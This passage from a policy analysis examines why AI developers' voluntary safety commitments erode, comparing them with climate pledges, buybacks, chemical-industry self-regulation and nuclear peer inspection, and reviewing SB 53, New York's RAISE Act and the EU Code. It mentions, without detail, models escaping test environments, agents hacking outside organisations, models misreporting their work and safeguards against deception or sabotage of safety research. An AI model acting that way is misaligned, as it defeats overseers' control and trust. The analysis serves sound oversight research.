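Anthropic also didn't have to give up much to reassure its critics. OpenAI had already paused twice since August and cancelled a model, so the risk of falling behind was lower than usual. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. In the earlier model, C is the loss from holding back. Here it was unusually low, and Anthropic may even have gained. The pause is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

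A discretionary pause also can't serve other people as the promise was supposed to. Rivals willing to hold back alongside Anthropic need to know in advance when it will stop, and employees and governments need a standard they can hold it to. Amodei said the training delay could go on if Anthropic is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, but CyberScoop and Nolan report no measure of what would satisfy it. Amodei also repeated that a general pause in AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, adding that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely.

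Anthropic could restore some of what it deleted without promising to pause regardless of circumstances. Karnofsky has said he keeps a document describing when he would favour a unilateral pause. If Anthropic adopted and published similar conditions, outsiders could compare them with what it does in January.

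## What do other industries show about which commitments last?

AI developers have had safety frameworks for only about three years, and few companies have one. Companies in older industries have made and abandoned far more promises, often about things outsiders can count, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide or shares bought. This has let researchers compare firms that kept their promises with firms that didn't, and look at the pressures on each.

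### Emissions targets that disappeared

In the 2010s many companies promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, traced what became of those promises at 1,041 firms. They used the surveys that companies fill in for CDP, the largest source of corporate climate data. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a firm's emissions from either its own operations or the energy it bought.

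Of these firms, 633 (61%) reported meeting their targets and 88 (8.5%) reported missing them. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets without giving a result. The pandemic explains little of this, because only 15% of those 320 stopped in 2020. One example is Finnair, Finland's national airline, whose financial statements did not mention its 2020 target when 2020 arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The company had instead set two new targets, for 2025 and 2045.

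Replacing a target can be an improvement, and Jiang and colleagues think some of the 320 firms moved to more ambitious goals. The 320 firms as a group had cut emissions about as much as the firms that met their targets. But among those that had promised to cut total emissions by a set amount, 63% would have missed their targets.

Firms faced almost no consequences for missing a target. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that failed, and only 26 of those firms disclosed the failure in them. News media covered three of the failures. The researchers found no significant reaction in share prices, environmental ratings, media sentiment or shareholder proposals, although media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved when firms announced their targets. With only 88 failures, the study could have missed a small penalty, but a penalty that small seems unlikely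 to change a company's plans.

FedEx and Kraft Heinz were exceptions. News headlines reported that they had missed their targets, and in the twelve trading days around the news, FedEx's shares fell by 4.2% and Kraft Heinz's by 5.8%, relative to what the market would predict. Both received environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Both had admitted the failure in their own reports, which is apparently how the media found out, so the public may end up punishing candid firms more than secretive ones, though two cases can't establish a pattern.

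Making companies disclose more may not solve this by itself. In countries that required environmental disclosure, 34% of the firms had targets that disappeared, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a firm under scrutiny may do itself less harm by dropping a target than by missing it. The countries differ in many other ways, and firms elsewhere may have exaggerated their successes. Still, if outsiders check only whether a company met its target, the company can avoid the check by withdrawing the target early.

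Companies still make climate promises even though accountability is weak. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025 and that many of those targets are at risk.

### BP's three targets for 2030

The oil company BP publicly changed its target twice. In 2019, it produced about 2.6 million barrels of oil and gas a day, excluding its share in the Russian company Rosneft.

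| Date | Planned output in 2030 (million barrels a day) | Change from 2019 | BP's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | About 1.5 | 40% lower | To move from oil towards low-carbon energy |
| February 2023 | About 2.0 | 25% lower | Customers and governments also needed secure, affordable energy |
| February 2025 | 2.3 to 2.5 | 4% to 12% lower | The move away from oil was slower than expected |

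BP's chief executive, Murray Auchincloss, said in 2025 that the company had gone "too far, too fast". Each revision looks moderate compared with the previous one, but together they shrank BP's promised production cut from about 1.1 million barrels a day to between 100,000 and 300,000.

BP had some good arguments. It set the first target during the pandemic, when demand for oil had collapsed, and energy prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. If BP had met the target by selling oil fields, the buyers could have pumped the same oil. The last argument resembles the race argument that Anthropic made for dropping its pause commitment, and it has the same weakness, because BP already knew when it set the target in 2020 that other companies could produce oil.

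BP's actions were public, so better monitoring would not have saved the target. High oil prices made the promise more expensive to keep, and the people best placed to punish BP wanted it to produce more. By 2025 the activist investor Elliott had bought a stake and was pressing the company for higher returns. Publicity protects a commitment only if the people watching want the company to keep it and have some power over the company.

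### Share buybacks that never happened

Investors often welcome a company's plan to buy back its own shares, because it returns cash that executives might otherwise waste. The plan says how many shares the company may buy but usually not when, so a company can announce a plan and then buy very few. In *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) studied this at 412 large and medium-sized US companies between 1985 and 1991. The companies adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. In an average year, a company with a plan bought only 9% of the shares still available under it.

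Companies carried out less of their buyback plans when the chief executive had more power over the board. Westphal and Zajac's measures of this power included whether the chief executive also chaired the board and how many directors had joined since the chief executive took office. Companies also bought back less stock if they shared directors with firms that had neglected their own buybacks, which suggests that boards learn from each other what they can get away with.

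These effects are statistically clear but small. By the study's estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in the chief executive's power lowered yearly purchases by about 0.4 percentage points, from an average of 9%. A more independent board would therefore have closed little of the gap between plans and purchases.

Some companies probably had good reasons to keep the cash, and a plan that permits purchases doesn't require them. But in the survey *Stock Repurchases And False Signals*, which received 218 responses from 642 firms, managers said that deliberately buying less than announced was common, unethical and damaging to a firm's credibility. They may have overestimated the damage, since in separate work Westphal and Zajac found no evidence that the stock market came to value buyback announcements less as unfulfilled plans accumulated.

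### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes covering pollution, worker safety and emergency planning, which every member had to adopt. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes set no limits on pollution, members assessed their own progress, and the association never expelled anyone for falling short.

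King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, which records each plant's chemical releases. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

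Members polluted more than comparable firms when they joined, and they then improved no faster than non-members and, in some analyses, more slowly. After the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by about 2. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report large reductions that had little to do with the programme.

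The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. The gap disappeared when King and Lenox compared firms with their own earlier records, though that comparison was limited because few firms joined or left after 1990. The study also didn't measure accidents, which were too rare to show much about any one firm.

King and Lenox suggest that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen". Without one, firms would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Once every firm displays the same code, it is harder for outsiders to tell careless firms from careful ones. AI safety frameworks could have the same effect, since almost any large developer can now say it has one.

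The chemical industry later tightened its programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman said it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, an essay by one of the study's researchers, cites a federal report that gave the research some credit for improving the programme. Published evidence of failure can therefore lead an industry to strengthen a weak commitment, at least where results are public.

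### Inspections and threats

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) found that the effect of threats on whether companies keep their promises is more complicated than Responsible Care's lack of penalties might suggest. They studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had promised to look for their own violations and report them to the government.

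Facilities were more likely to keep their promises if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had poor records or had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on a firm's sense of obligation but can't replace enforcement.

This is consistent with what King and Lenox found. A company that makes a promise to escape a penalty has what it wanted once the threat is gone, whereas regular inspections give it a continuing reason to do what it promised. Close monitoring of competitors may also help, because a firm then has less reason to fear that they are saving money by cheating. The finding suggests that pledges AI developers make mainly to head off a law may not last once the law is no longer a threat.

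Customers, as well as governments, can act as inspectors. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms in China that were certified as meeting international management standards. The firms chose how thoroughly to comply based partly on how closely their customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from those customers.

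### Why the nuclear industry's inspections have lasted

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. US nuclear operators responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants. INPO still operates more than four decades later. It wrote part of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in May 2026.

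The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends experienced plant operators to look for problems at nuclear plants. It gives each plant a numerical grade, keeps the assessment confidential and follows up on what it finds, according to slides by James Ellis, a former head of the institute. Chief executives from across the industry take part, so the managers of a badly run plant have to explain its problems to people who know the industry well enough to judge their excuses.

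The operators have a strong reason to criticise each other. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of other reactors have to help pay. Another serious accident could also turn the public against every plant in the country. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's book and the main study of INPO, takes its title from this shared exposure. The exposure works much like the hostages in Schelling's and Williamson's theories, except that each company's competitors partly control whether it loses its hostage.

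Insurance gives each plant a financial stake in that common interest. Ellis lists insurance rates among the things that hold operators accountable. Devanney, a blogger who strongly favours INPO over the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Membership is formally voluntary, but a company that left might be unable to operate.

The NRC backs INPO's oversight with the legal power to close a plant. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, report that INPO twice showed the NRC an assessment it had made of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

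People in the industry play this down. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credited INPO's success to involved chief executives and tough private reviews, not to federal authority and penalties. Both accounts could be right, since a threat can keep people cooperative even if no one uses it. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore oil after BP's 2010 spill, the commission's co-chairman said the body should supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported.

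INPO's results look impressive, but the evidence for its success is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care did little. US reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% by the late 2000s. Wolak and Taylor, who compared how the nuclear and financial industries manage risk, credit INPO with close monitoring and strong incentives. But running time measures reliability more directly than safety. The government also tightened its own rules after the accident, and there is no identical industry without INPO to compare it with.

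The system has also failed badly at least once. In 2001 NRC inspectors were so worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that they drafted an emergency order to shut it down. Senior officials held off, partly to spare the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. In February 2002, after INPO had been inspecting plants for two decades, workers checked the reactor and found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel.

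### How much of this would work for AI?

A single team of outside experts could monitor all the leading AI developers, because there are so few of them. But a developer may release several models in a year, while a nuclear reactor stays much the same for decades. An inspector who visited every year or two would mostly study models the company had already replaced. Monitors would need continuous access, closer to what Anthropic has given METR, and some way to report a problem without the developer's permission.

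Monitors would also need regular data. King and Lenox could study the chemical industry because plants reported routine releases, and disasters alone would have given them very little evidence. For AI, the nearest equivalents are events such as a model leaving its test environment or a user getting past the safeguards. These are imperfect guides to catastrophic risk, but waiting for a catastrophe to find out which developer was careless would be worse. Monitors could also keep a public list of each developer's commitments and count any deletion as a result in its own right. This would be cheap and would address the main gap in the emissions record.

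Penalties are harder to transfer to AI. King and Lenox point out that antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement, and an agreement among five or six AI companies would attract particular suspicion. Expulsion from a voluntary group would do little harm unless membership gave companies something they needed. Insurers or large customers could provide that by dealing only with developers that pass inspection. But customers mostly care about harm to themselves. A bank will insist that a model doesn't leak its data, but has much less reason to check whether it would help a stranger make a virus.

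A regulator with the power to stop a release would fill part of this gap, as the NRC does for INPO. But such power isn't enough if officials hesitate to use it on a valuable business, as they did at Davis-Besse, and a leading AI company is worth far more than a power station.

Shared exposure is the most interesting feature to copy, because it would give developers a financial stake in each other's safety. Suppose Larkfield and five rivals join a pool in which, if any member's model causes a disaster, each of the others must pay $2 billion towards the damage. Larkfield then skips its laboratory test, raising its chance of causing a disaster that year by one percentage point. Each rival's expected cost rises by $20 million, or $100 million for the five together, so they would have reason to pay for inspectors and complain about any lapses the inspectors found. Without the pool, a rival might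 expect to benefit from an accident by winning Larkfield's customers.

AI developers already share some exposure, since a disaster at one could bring strict laws for all of them. That shared exposure seems weak so far. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training, but Anthropic saw no need to. Anthropic may have been right, but its decision is also what we would expect if it thought a rival's accident would affect only the rival. The nuclear industry organised itself only after an event much more frightening than this attack.

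A pool would also work badly for the most extreme harms. Insurers have almost no past claims to base prices on, and a large enough catastrophe would cost more than all six companies could pay. Beyond that point, a worse outcome would cost a developer nothing more. The nuclear industry has the same problem, which is one reason it relies on inspection before an accident as well as payment afterwards.

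Competition may be the biggest obstacle to a peer-review body for AI developers modelled on INPO. Rees noted that government regulation reduced competition between nuclear operators, so an operator that spent more on safety had less reason to fear losing business. A well-run plant also broke down less and sold more electricity, so INPO's standards helped to pay for themselves. AI developers have a similar incentive to fix models that misreport their work, since customers dislike such models. They have no such incentive to pause training while a rival continues, so a peer-review body would have the most trouble holding them to a commitment to pause.

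## Can law stop a developer from withdrawing a commitment?

A government can hold competing developers to the same rule whether or not they agree to it. California, New York and the European Union have each passed laws that require the largest AI developers to manage severe risks from their models and explain how they do it. But these laws leave most of a safety framework's content to the developer. A developer that finds one of its own rules too burdensome can usually replace it with a weaker one, as long as it publishes or reports the change.

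### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, "comply with" it, and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

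SB 53 therefore makes part of a safety framework legally binding. If Larkfield skips its promised laboratory test while the virus rule stands, it breaks the law. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Nobody else can sue over the breach, but the act protects employees who work on these risks if they report a breach to the attorney general. That protection is useful because outsiders can rarely tell that a company has skipped a test.

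The act puts few limits on what the framework contains. A developer has to describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside testers, but the act sets no thresholds and requires no particular test. It also doesn't define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted, and it sets no standard for the justification, so one paragraph could cover fifty changes. A developer that described a major weakening of its commitments as routine editing might break the act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it could show that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

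The act also defines "catastrophic" narrowly. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the model must have helped someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime without supervision, or escaped control. Google's weapons pledge would mostly fall outside this definition. The act would not bind OpenAI to its promise of computing power for superalignment unless OpenAI had written the promise into its framework.

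Legislators considered tougher versions of the act. One bill analysis for the California State Assembly describes yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers had followed their own frameworks, but the final act doesn't include them. A later analysis for the California Legislature lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In the earlier worked example, Larkfield would accept a six-month delay only if it expected a legal penalty of more than $300 million, so even a $10 million maximum would have influenced it mainly through the bad publicity of a lawsuit.

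### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed a rewritten version that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

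The rewritten text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same duty to follow a published framework and the same 30-day deadline for justifying a material modification. It is slightly stricter about content, requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act.

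New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office can write rules and may add reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. This could be the most important difference from California, because the office might be able to make developers list their changes without a new law.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU regulates the content of frameworks more closely. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, those large enough to affect society as a whole. Developers can rely on a voluntary Code of Practice to comply, according to the European Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

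The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a developer that updates its safety framework to include a changelog "describing how and why" it did so. The developer must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the update. It must also review the framework every twelve months, or sooner if there are signs, such as a serious incident, that the framework is inadequate, and record any failures to follow it and the reasons for them.

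The Code also limits what a developer can write in its safety framework, which must be "at least state-of-the-art". For the main risks, the framework must set measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. (Anthropic dropped a similar commitment in March 2025.) Most importantly, a developer may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Anthropic has signed the Code, so it remains subject to a similar requirement in Europe even though it withdrew its own pause commitment.

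The developer still sets the criteria for what is acceptable and decides whether a model meets them. Many of the Code's duties also depend on what is "appropriate", which can mean following best practice. The Code defines best practice as what developers accept as best at the time, so if they all lowered their standards, some of the Code's requirements would weaken too.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also make a developer reduce a risk or withdraw a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If Larkfield had worldwide revenue of $20 billion, the largest fine would be $600 million. Larkfield would then accept even the six-month delay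 if it thought a full fine was more likely than not.

That chance is probably much lower at present. The Commission says its preferred first step is "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The research group Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget look too small for its job, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
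|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes, with fines possible since August |
| Who receives a revised framework | The public, within 30 days | The public, within 30 days | The AI Office, within five business days; the public may get a summary |
| Explanation required | A justification | A justification | A changelog giving the changes and reasons |
| Minimum content | Ten subjects | Ten subjects, in detail | State-of-the-art methods, and no going ahead with unacceptable risk |
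| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### Could federal law displace the state rules?

By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and the federal government. A military contract might therefore free a developer from part of its framework, but only if the developer could not satisfy both the contract and that part of the framework.

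In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported. The state laws stand for now, because an executive order can't repeal them. The agencies would have to persuade a court to block them, or Congress would have to pass a law of its own, which it does not appear to have done by early December 2026. Meanwhile, companies have begun adopting a "self-regulatory" safety framework that Trump laid out, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

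### Taking one revision through each law

Suppose Larkfield finds in February 2027 that a new model has crossed its virus threshold. On 1 March, it replaces its commitment to the laboratory test with a promise to "consider outside testing where appropriate". It plans to release the model on 10 March without a test.

In California, Larkfield could not lawfully have released the model under the old rule. After changing the rule, it has until 31 March, three weeks after the release, to publish the new text and its justification. But it must publish a separate report on the model by the day of release, and that report must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A careful reader could therefore learn on 10 March that no laboratory had tested the model, and find out up to three weeks later that Larkfield had dropped the rule.

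The act doesn't make clear whether Larkfield must keep following the published rule until it publishes the new one. If it must, the release on 10 March breaks the law. Larkfield could avoid the problem by posting the new text on 9 March.

The dates would be the same in New York. New York's attorney general could argue that "where appropriate" does not describe Larkfield's approach in detail, but Larkfield could respond by describing a weak procedure in detail.

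In the EU, Larkfield has to send the AI Office the full new framework and its changelog by 8 March. The Code also requires a developer to approve its framework at least two weeks before a release. The text is unclear on whether this applies to updates. If it does, Larkfield can't release the model before 15 March. Larkfield must also send the office a report on the model that explains why the risk is acceptable and, if no outside evaluator took part, how it meets the Code's conditions for doing without one.

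The AI Office could reject these explanations and order Larkfield to add safeguards or withdraw the model. But Larkfield doesn't need the office's approval to release the model, so the office might not act until customers had been using it for weeks. Even so, of the three regulators, only the AI Office could clearly object that the new rule is too weak. The American officials could object only to how Larkfield described the rule or to a failure to follow it.

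### Enforceable promises tend to shrink

A law that punishes developers for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write rules that are easy to keep. Under SB 53, a developer that names a laboratory and a passing score takes on more legal risk than one that promises to consider testing. Careful lawyers may therefore advise a company to promise only what it is certain to do.

The law can also give a company a lower standard to aim for. Microsoft cited regulatory obligations when it lengthened the interval between its framework discussions from six months to twelve. Both SB 53 and the EU Code set twelve months as the maximum interval between reviews, so Microsoft could have kept the six-month interval under either.

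Anthropic dealt with the problem by dividing its promises between two documents. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go beyond them. Two months later, it withdrew its pause commitment by changing the voluntary policy. OpenAI has a similar arrangement in Europe with its Frontier Governance Framework.

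A good argument for this division is that companies would stop publishing ambitions if every one could lead to a fine, and outsiders would lose a standard to hold them to. But the division also leaves the promises people care about most in the document that is easiest to change. An employee or customer who hears that a company's safety framework is now legally binding might reasonably assume that its best-known promises are binding too.

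Keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its SB 53 framework might not fully protect Anthropic in court. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, which describes the policy well. The attorney general could argue that the policy is part of Anthropic's framework, whatever the company calls it. The law's ban on misleading statements also applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document.

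### Enforcement so far

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, about six weeks after the act took effect. According to Fortune (2026), the complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the company did not appear to have put them in place.

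OpenAI said the group had misread an "ambiguous" passage. In OpenAI's view, a model needed those safeguards only if its cyber abilities came with the ability to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI had explained this in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

OpenAI may have been right about what it originally meant, but the dispute shows how a developer can loosen a rule without revising it. If it interprets a vague passage narrowly when the passage first applies, it can argue that it has modified nothing and so doesn't have to give the public a justification. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a breach would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He told Fortune that developers must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest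 about it.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no penalty appears to have followed. In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including assessments of the danger of losing control of the models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

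California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has moved faster on the Hugging Face attack. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company in mid-November. The office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect people. The suit also calls the company a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

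A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with the safety or rights of the public. Whether OpenAI created one doesn't depend on what its framework promised, so OpenAI could not escape the claim by rewriting the framework. SB 53 applies less clearly to the attack because it counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone is hurt or killed. If the nuisance claim succeeds, this older, general rule may restrain AI developers more than SB 53, which was written for them.

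The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them. No developer appears to have been fined yet for breaking its framework, so companies have little evidence of what penalty a breach would bring.

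### When a safety claim becomes a misstatement

Consumer-protection law punishes companies that mislead the public, including about safety. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing the company of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal safety warnings while it marketed the product, including to children (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The state also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable. That could matter more than the size of any fine, because an executive who would risk the company's money might be more careful with their own.

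But a withdrawn promise is a misstatement only if the company misled people when it spoke, for example by promising a test it never intended to run or by repeating a promise after deciding to drop it. According to one employee, Anthropic kept publishing its "public commitment" while staff were discussing something like version 3.0. This would be deceptive only if the company had already decided to withdraw the commitment, and nothing public shows that it had.

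Regulators have occasionally stopped a company from changing a promise that people had already relied on. In 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses and had promised not to rent out its customers' personal information. The company rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new version to information it had collected under the old one, which the FTC called an unfair practice. However, Gateway's customers had given it something specific in return for its promise, while most people who benefit from a safety framework have given the developer nothing. Employees who took a job because of the framework might have a better claim.

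Securities law protects investors in AI developers, including Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026. Before a company first sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement describing its business and risks. People who buy those shares can sue the company over a materially false claim in that document without proving that it meant to deceive them. If the document warns that the company may change its safety policies, a later change is harder to challenge.

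Courts also treat general statements about ethics leniently. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive had broken the company's code of ethics, but in 2017 a federal appeals court rejected investors' claim over the code because it was aspirational. Like SB 53, this leniency gives companies a reason to be vague, since a statement that a company takes safety seriously is harder to sue over than a commitment that names a laboratory and a date.

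Shareholders also can't recover damages unless they have lost money. If Larkfield drops its laboratory test and launches six months earlier, its share price may well rise. BP's investors hoped for the same result when they pressed the company to produce more oil. Larkfield's shareholders would have a claim if the company had hidden the change and the share price fell when a disaster exposed it. Securities law therefore discourages companies from hiding the withdrawal of a commitment much more than it discourages the withdrawal itself.

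### How the law could go further

The least burdensome reform would require developers to list every material change to a framework and say whether it tightens or loosens the rules, since they now leave most such changes out or describe them vaguely. Legislators would have to define "material", which SB 53 doesn't do. They could also require a redline, which software can produce in seconds, to show changes that a developer considered too small to list. In the earlier model, these requirements would raise the chance that outsiders notice a change without increasing the penalty for making it. They would help most with quiet changes, and would have made little difference to Anthropic's pause commitment, which the company withdrew in public.

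Legal minimum standards would do more. If a statute required Larkfield's laboratory test, the company could delete its virus rule and still have to run the test. But legislators might choose a test that is out of date within a year. The EU avoids this by requiring whatever is state of the art, but a developer can argue for a long time about what that means. A specialist regulator that could update precise standards on a fixed schedule would be better than either, provided it could hire people who understand the models.

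US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reported that the bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a violation lasting six months would cost about $45 million. That is far more than California can seek for one violation, but Larkfield would still save money by breaking the rule if compliance cost $400 million.

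Amodei proposed stronger government powers in November 2026. His plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could also block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training resembles a licence, because a developer could continue only as long as the government allowed it. This restraint would still apply however the developer changed its own framework.

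David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. The worry has some basis, because a company of Anthropic's size can easily pay for assessments and host a team of evaluators, while a small competitor might not be able to afford either. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, as SB 53 does with its $500 million revenue threshold. But this exemption leaves a gap if dangerous models become cheap to build, and California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers might one day need rules too. Anthropic's self-interest is a good reason to examine the plan's thresholds, but it doesn't show that the plan would fail.

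A more serious objection is that a government could use these powers against commitments it dislikes. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but had to use procurement laws to do so. If the government could also stop Anthropic's training runs, it could offer to let them continue if Anthropic dropped those limits. To prevent this, a law would have to allow blocking a model only for specific safety risks and let a court review each decision quickly.

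## Which company structures make a commitment hard to reverse?

A developer can give someone outside its management a say over its decisions before a government requires it. OpenAI has a nonprofit parent for this purpose, and Anthropic has a trust. Staff at both companies have also sometimes acted as a check. These arrangements protect a commitment only if managers can't easily remove them once they get in the way.

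A safety committee can be easy or hard to abolish depending on how it was set up, even if its powers are the same. Suppose Larkfield's directors create a committee that can stop a launch. If they did this by an ordinary vote, they can abolish it by another vote the day it objects to something. If they wrote it into the company's charter, the legal document that sets its basic rules, they would also need a shareholder vote, which takes weeks and attracts attention. If they had also signed an agreement with a state to keep the committee, they would have to persuade the state or beat it in court. Even then, nobody can be sure the committee's powers work until it tries to stop something the managers want.

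### OpenAI's board fires its chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to make AGI benefit all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a company that could take money from investors, with two safeguards. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and the company capped investors' profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

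Four of OpenAI's six directors voted to fire Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Their votes were enough, and no shareholder could overrule them. But within days more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

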